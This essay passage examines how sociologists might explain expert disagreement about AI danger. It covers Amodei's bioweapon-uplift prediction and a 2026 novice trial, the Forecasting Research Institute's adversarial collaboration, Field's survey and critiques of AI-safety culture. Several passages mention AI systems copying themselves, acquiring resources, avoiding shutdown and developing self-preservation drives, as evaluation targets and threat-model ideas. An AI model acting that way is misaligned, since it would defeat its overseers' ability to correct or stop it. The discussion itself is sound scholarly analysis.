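On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks. His company had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity experts and found that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't get from search engines or textbooks. The AI systems of the time could supply some of this knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from the rate of progress and said there was a substantial risk that systems would be able to fill all the gaps within two to three years.

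This prediction covers a fixed period, July 2025 to July 2026, so it is easier to check than Wiener's. But Amodei predicted a substantial risk, which is compatible with either outcome. If someone gives each of ten dangers a 20% chance and two of them occur, he has forecast well, even though eight did not occur. To judge the accuracy of a single forecast of this kind, we would need to compare it with others by the same person.

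#### The trial of 2026

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues reported the most direct test in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, they had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps biologists take to produce a virus. They randomly assigned each novice to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models.

In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but this difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI made the novices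 less likely to succeed, to 2.62.

The trial is only weak evidence against Amodei. Novices with the best available help mostly failed, but only four or five people in each group completed the core tasks. A trial of this size would usually have missed even a doubling of the completion rate, from about five people to ten. The researchers also tested models from mid-2025, the very beginning of Amodei's period, so the results are little guide to the models available at the end of it.

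Trained biologists also mattered, since one who lacks a single specialised piece of knowledge might gain much more from an AI system than a beginner who has never grown cells. The trial is good evidence that the novices needed practical skill as well as knowledge. This is a weakness in Amodei's argument, which was mainly about missing knowledge.

Developers' own assessments are more worrying but also inconclusive. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to do harm, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Help for well-resourced groups is serious, but Amodei had predicted that AI would enable many more people to carry out attacks. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and its chief executive had made a public prediction on the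 subject.

The outcome is still uncertain. The trial is some evidence that he expected too much too soon for beginners, but Anthropic's assessment gives some support to his worry about more capable groups.

#### Explaining the prediction before the outcome is known

Laudan's rule lets us ask now whether the evidence of July 2023 supported a substantial risk, while someone who sorts predictions by whether they came true would have to wait before explaining Amodei's prediction. Amodei had seen AI systems improve quickly and had the results of a relevant study. He had less evidence that better models would fill the remaining gaps.

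The rule also gives different results for Amodei and his audience. The senators hadn't seen the details of the study, so they had to decide whether to trust him. Suppose one senator believed him because experts had taken part in the study, and another because he disliked technology companies and welcomed bad news about them. The rule would allow a sociologist to explain only the second senator's belief. Yet she could learn a good deal by asking how the first senator came to trust those experts and not others, just as she could with the two physics students who each trusted a supervisor.

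Bloor would begin with Amodei's position as head of Anthropic, a company that presented itself as unusually careful. A warning from him could attract customers, staff and favourable attention from politicians. Regulation might also be easier for a well-funded company to bear than for a small one, but strict regulation could have limited what Anthropic could sell. Companies that gave their models away had their own interest in thinking the danger small, since they couldn't take a model back once people had copied it.

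His position also gave him better evidence, because he could read unpublished tests commissioned by the company he ran. To explain why people inside AI companies worried about biological weapons earlier than many outsiders, a sociologist would have to consider this access along with their interests. If she found that outside biologists became just as worried once they saw the same tests, that would suggest that access mattered more than loyalty to the company. Experts disputed whether the tests justified the insiders' worry, and under Laudan's rule, as in Weber's case, she would have to wait until someone had settled that question.

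## When experts disagree about what was rational to believe about AI danger

A sociologist who follows Laudan's rule has to know whether a belief was rational before she can explain it. Laudan could judge the early Copernicans at leisure because their dispute had ended centuries earlier. The dispute about AI danger is still going on, and the experts who might advise her are taking part in it.

Their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse nearly as final) differ widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses of 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% from Roman Yampolskiy. All three are computer scientists, and LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in their field. The sociologist will therefore get different answers about which belief the evidence supports, depending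 on which expert she asks.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration to try to find out why such disagreements last. In this kind of project, opponents work together to discover what divides them and what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the work.

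The institute recruited 11 sceptics, who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events in general, and two were experts in a relevant field. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

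Over eight weeks, the participants made forecasts and argued on a forum. Every two weeks, they also met an opponent on a video call, where each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read recommended essays on AI danger and put questions to outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
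|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the second row. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

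They also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer. The best one was whether METR (which later reported on the Hugging Face attack) or a similar group would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a positive finding would widen the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, while a negative one would narrow it to about 19. Both thought a negative finding more likely, so the researchers expected the gap to shrink on average by about 5%, to 21.5 points. Several such questions together might explain more of the disagreement, but the researchers didn't ask for forecasts on combinations.

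The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group.

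### Which group was rational?

Neither forecast breaks any rule of probability. A chance of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and a chance of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. To move a sceptic from 0.1% to 25%, new evidence would have to be 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Evidence that is only twice as likely would move the sceptic to 0.2% and the concerned participant to 40%. So they could both respond correctly to everything they learned in eight weeks and still be far apart because their initial forecasts were so different.

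The verdict therefore depends on which starting point was reasonable. Both groups generalised from the past, but from different parts of it. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the large animals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The groups also disagreed about theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

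Laudan would tell the sociologist to judge by the best methods available at the time, but it isn't clear who knows what those methods are. Most of the evidence that superforecasters are accurate comes from questions about the next two years or so. The safety researchers know more about AI, but the institute chose them because they were worried. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* quotes Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who wrote that no academic or other field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, told 80,000 Hours that the experts and the accurate forecasters "might both be wrong".

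| If the sociologist decides that | Laudan's rule lets her explain |
|---|---|
| only the concerned participants were rational | the sceptics' beliefs |
| only the sceptics were rational | the concerned participants' beliefs |
| the evidence supported both views equally well | why each person chose one view over the other |
| neither group was rational | everyone's beliefs |

So she could do four different studies of the same 22 people, and she would have to choose one before looking into how any of them came to believe what they do.

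Laudan could reply that experts disagreed in the 1590s too, and that a historian has to use her own judgment. This is reasonable. The bank customer who based his prediction on a film had poor reasons, whatever the experts think about AI, and Laudan's rule works best in cases like his, where hardly anyone would defend the person's reasons. But to decide between these two groups, the sociologist has to decide which comparison with the past is better, and that is what the groups disagree about. Members of the group she ruled against would probably reject her explanation of their beliefs because they rejected her verdict. Laudan's rule therefore works worst for the disputes that most need explaining.

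### Unfamiliar arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) offered a simpler explanation, that many sceptics don't know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied AI, and 111 answered. Of the respondents, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew certain ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

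The answers formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will have reason to protect itself and gather resources. He also asked about scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Only 15% of those who knew this idea well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with such ideas than from disagreement with them. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes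 further, citing him as having shown that the disagreement comes partly from how much of the arguments people have seen.

The survey doesn't establish this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

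The safety researchers in the sample could produce such a correlation by themselves. Suppose there are ten safety researchers, all of whom know an idea and none of whom thinks the risks are overstated, and 100 other experts, 20 of whom know the idea. Half of those 20 think the risks are overstated, and so do half of the other 80. Among these 100 experts, knowing the idea makes no difference. But in the whole sample, 10 of the 30 people who know the idea (33%) think the risks are overstated, compared with 40 of the 80 who don't know it (50%).

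Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the texts had an effect. Each text took less than five minutes to read, which may be too little to change anyone's mind. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why some academics have never worried about AI, but it can't explain the views of the sceptics in the institute's project, who had weeks of exposure to the arguments, could state them well, and still finished at 0.12%.

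Field doesn't treat the two sides alike. The most worried people in his survey knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others. He attributes this to their interest in future systems. He suggests that ignorance of safety research makes people sceptical, but he doesn't suggest that knowing less about machine learning made the others worried. Under Laudan's rule, he would have to argue that the sceptics' beliefs were unreasonable before explaining them this way. He warns that undue alarm could also be harmful, but he assumes that the results of safety research are "well-backed".

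The rule causes Field a further problem. An engineer who has never encountered the argument about instrumental convergence may be rational, given what she knows, to think AI is harmless. If so, the rule forbids a sociologist from explaining her belief by pointing out that nobody taught her the argument. The same problem arose for Levy's view that many mistaken people reason well from poor information.

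### Explaining the worry

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a much broader social explanation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is their acronym for a group of related ideologies, including transhumanism (the hope of improving human beings through technology) and longtermism (the view that the distant future has great moral weight). Many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, and Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motivation comes from values rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

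Gebru and Torres mainly explain a goal, while Laudan's rule is about beliefs. Globaia says in its notes on their paper that the claim concerns the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies. But Gebru and Torres also say that the movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability, and a reader could easily take this to explain why people say AGI is dangerous.

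Laudan would then ask whether they had first shown that AGI isn't dangerous. They haven't, and they seem to believe nearly the opposite. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks because people can develop safety protocols for those. This is an argument against building AGI, and also a reason to worry if somebody builds it anyway.

The dates also make it hard to trace the worry to these ideologies. Globaia places the start of transhumanism as a movement in the late 1980s, but Wiener published his argument about badly stated purposes in 1960. The movement can't explain where Wiener got his argument, though it may help explain how such arguments reached the people who now work on AI.

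An origin in eugenics also doesn't show that a goal is bad or a belief false. Karl Pearson's interest in eugenics may have influenced his choice of coefficient, but that influence is no basis for judging the coefficient. Gebru and Torres make a stronger argument when they claim that discriminatory attitudes are still widespread among people building AGI, because those attitudes could affect the systems being built.

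Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied worried people more directly. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, also published in *First Monday*, in 2024, describes how several communities came together around AI safety. These communities were interested in existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. The paper examines four ways the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

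Ahmed and her colleagues call their aim "a rich analytical description" of this community, not a refutation of what its members believe. Laudan would have required them to refute those beliefs first. Bloor wouldn't, but he would also want a study of parallel communities, which they chose not to explore in depth. We learn how forums and prizes may keep people worried about AI, but not whether conferences and company seminars keep other people calm in the same way.

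The abstract of Ahmed's Princeton talk says that understanding this culture is "crucial to evaluating" the community's claims. That reverses Laudan's order, in which the evaluation comes first. She is right about at least some kinds of evidence. Suppose a foundation offers prizes for essays on AI danger, and the judges prefer alarming ones. Ten alarming winners are then weaker evidence about AI than ten alarming essays picked at random, and we need to know about the judges to see this. But a sound argument in one of the essays is still sound, whoever paid for it.

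Journalists have given cruder explanations. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Washington Post* article about how students at elite universities became fixated on an AI apocalypse. The article called the danger "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who thought claims about it sounded "closer to a religion than research". Every danger is hypothetical until it happens, so calling this one hypothetical hardly shows that the students were unreasonable to worry. The comparison with religion offers a social explanation of their worry before anyone has shown that they lacked good reasons.

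### Explaining the dismissal

Andrew Ng made the best-known dismissal of AI danger in 2015, when he compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no "realistic path" to such a danger from the systems people were working on at the time. He repeated the comparison in a written answer, *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He argued that AI was still very limited and that nearly all its economic value came from supervised learning, in which people train a system on examples labeled with the correct answers.

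Ng worked for a company that made money from AI. Under Laudan's rule, someone who explained his opinion by commercial interest would first have to show that his reasons were too weak to explain his belief. Burrell and Metcalf (2024) make a more general claim of this kind in *Introduction for the special issue*. They argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Laudan's requirement would also apply to anyone who used this claim about a whole field to explain Ng's belief.

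Ng's reasons showed that the systems of 2015 weren't about to wipe anyone out. They gave less support to his advice not to worry yet, which depends on how much warning we will get and how long we need to prepare. Mars would presumably fill up over many generations, and the settlers would notice, but Wiener had argued that machines might act too fast for anyone to correct them. Much of the disagreement between the institute's two groups was also about whether AI danger would arrive slowly, so Ng's critics can't simply assume that he was unreasonable. In Field's survey, 42% of the experts still agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

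Commercial interest also explains only part of what Ng said. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng used the Mars comparison again at a conference in San Francisco, where he also predicted that robots would take people's jobs. If Ng had only wanted to make the public comfortable with Baidu's products, he would probably have left out that prediction. Dario Amodei also had an AI company's interests to consider, but he told the Senate in 2023 that the danger was substantial. An interest in selling AI can't by itself explain why Ng dismissed the danger and Amodei warned of it.

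### The same questions for both camps

Someone giving a symmetrical account would ask the same questions of people who worry about AI and people who don't. The evidence above suggests some answers.

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for their work? | For some, foundations such as Open Philanthropy, or AI companies such as Amodei's | For some, AI companies such as Baidu |
| What have they studied? | More safety theory and slightly less practical machine learning, according to Field | Less safety theory, according to Field |
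| Whom do they trust? | Leading alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue human values | Not those researchers, for most sceptics in the institute's project |

The last row comes from another of the institute's questions. The researchers asked participants how their forecasts would change if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the danger. The concerned group would have become much less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't have changed their forecasts. One said the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he wasn't sure he should follow them if they changed their minds.

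But the sceptics relied on other people too. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. So trust in peers may help explain both groups' beliefs, just as trust in a supervisor explained both physics students' beliefs about Weber's waves. The two groups also have different peers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities.

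Rosenberg and colleagues think people would follow their peers mainly because they would assume the peers had learned something new. But people may also follow their peers to fit in, and we can't tell from the forecasts which reason applies. A sociologist could learn more by interviewing students before and after some of them join a safety group. If those who join start with the same opinions as the others and become more worried later, their new colleagues or what they read there probably influenced them. If they were more worried from the start, they may have chosen colleagues who agreed with them.

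The strong programme's reflexivity requirement extends these questions to the people who study the dispute. Open Philanthropy paid for the institute's project and helped choose the concerned group. Field carried out his survey during a Cambridge fellowship, which also supplied most of the safety researchers in his sample. These facts don't discredit the results, but the second is a good reason to check whether Field's correlations hold without those researchers.

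### What changed people's minds

Laudan could fairly object that a sociologist might know who paid, taught and befriended everyone in both camps and still miss the argument that persuaded one of them. Karnofsky came to think AI risk more important than he once had, and said that an open letter and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* led him to reconsider. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* reports this, but concludes that effective altruists relied mainly on "entrepreneurial intuition" to judge how urgent AI safety was. That may be right, but to find out whether Bostrom's arguments mattered to Karnofsky, we would need to know whether he would have returned to his earlier view if someone had found a serious mistake in them.

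The institute's project has a clearer example. One concerned participant lowered his forecast because he had come to better understand how often other species died out after humans appeared. His employer, education and friends presumably stayed much the same throughout the eight weeks, so they can't explain why he changed his mind when he did, but the argument about extinctions can. His background might still help explain why he found that argument convincing when ten other people in his group apparently didn't.

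Bloor could accept all this, since by 1981 he was asking only that investigators consider every kind of cause. But a sociologist who follows this rule has to study both camps' arguments as carefully as their funding. If she records that Karnofsky read Bostrom, she should also record that Ng had spent years building supervised learning systems and knew how little they could do.
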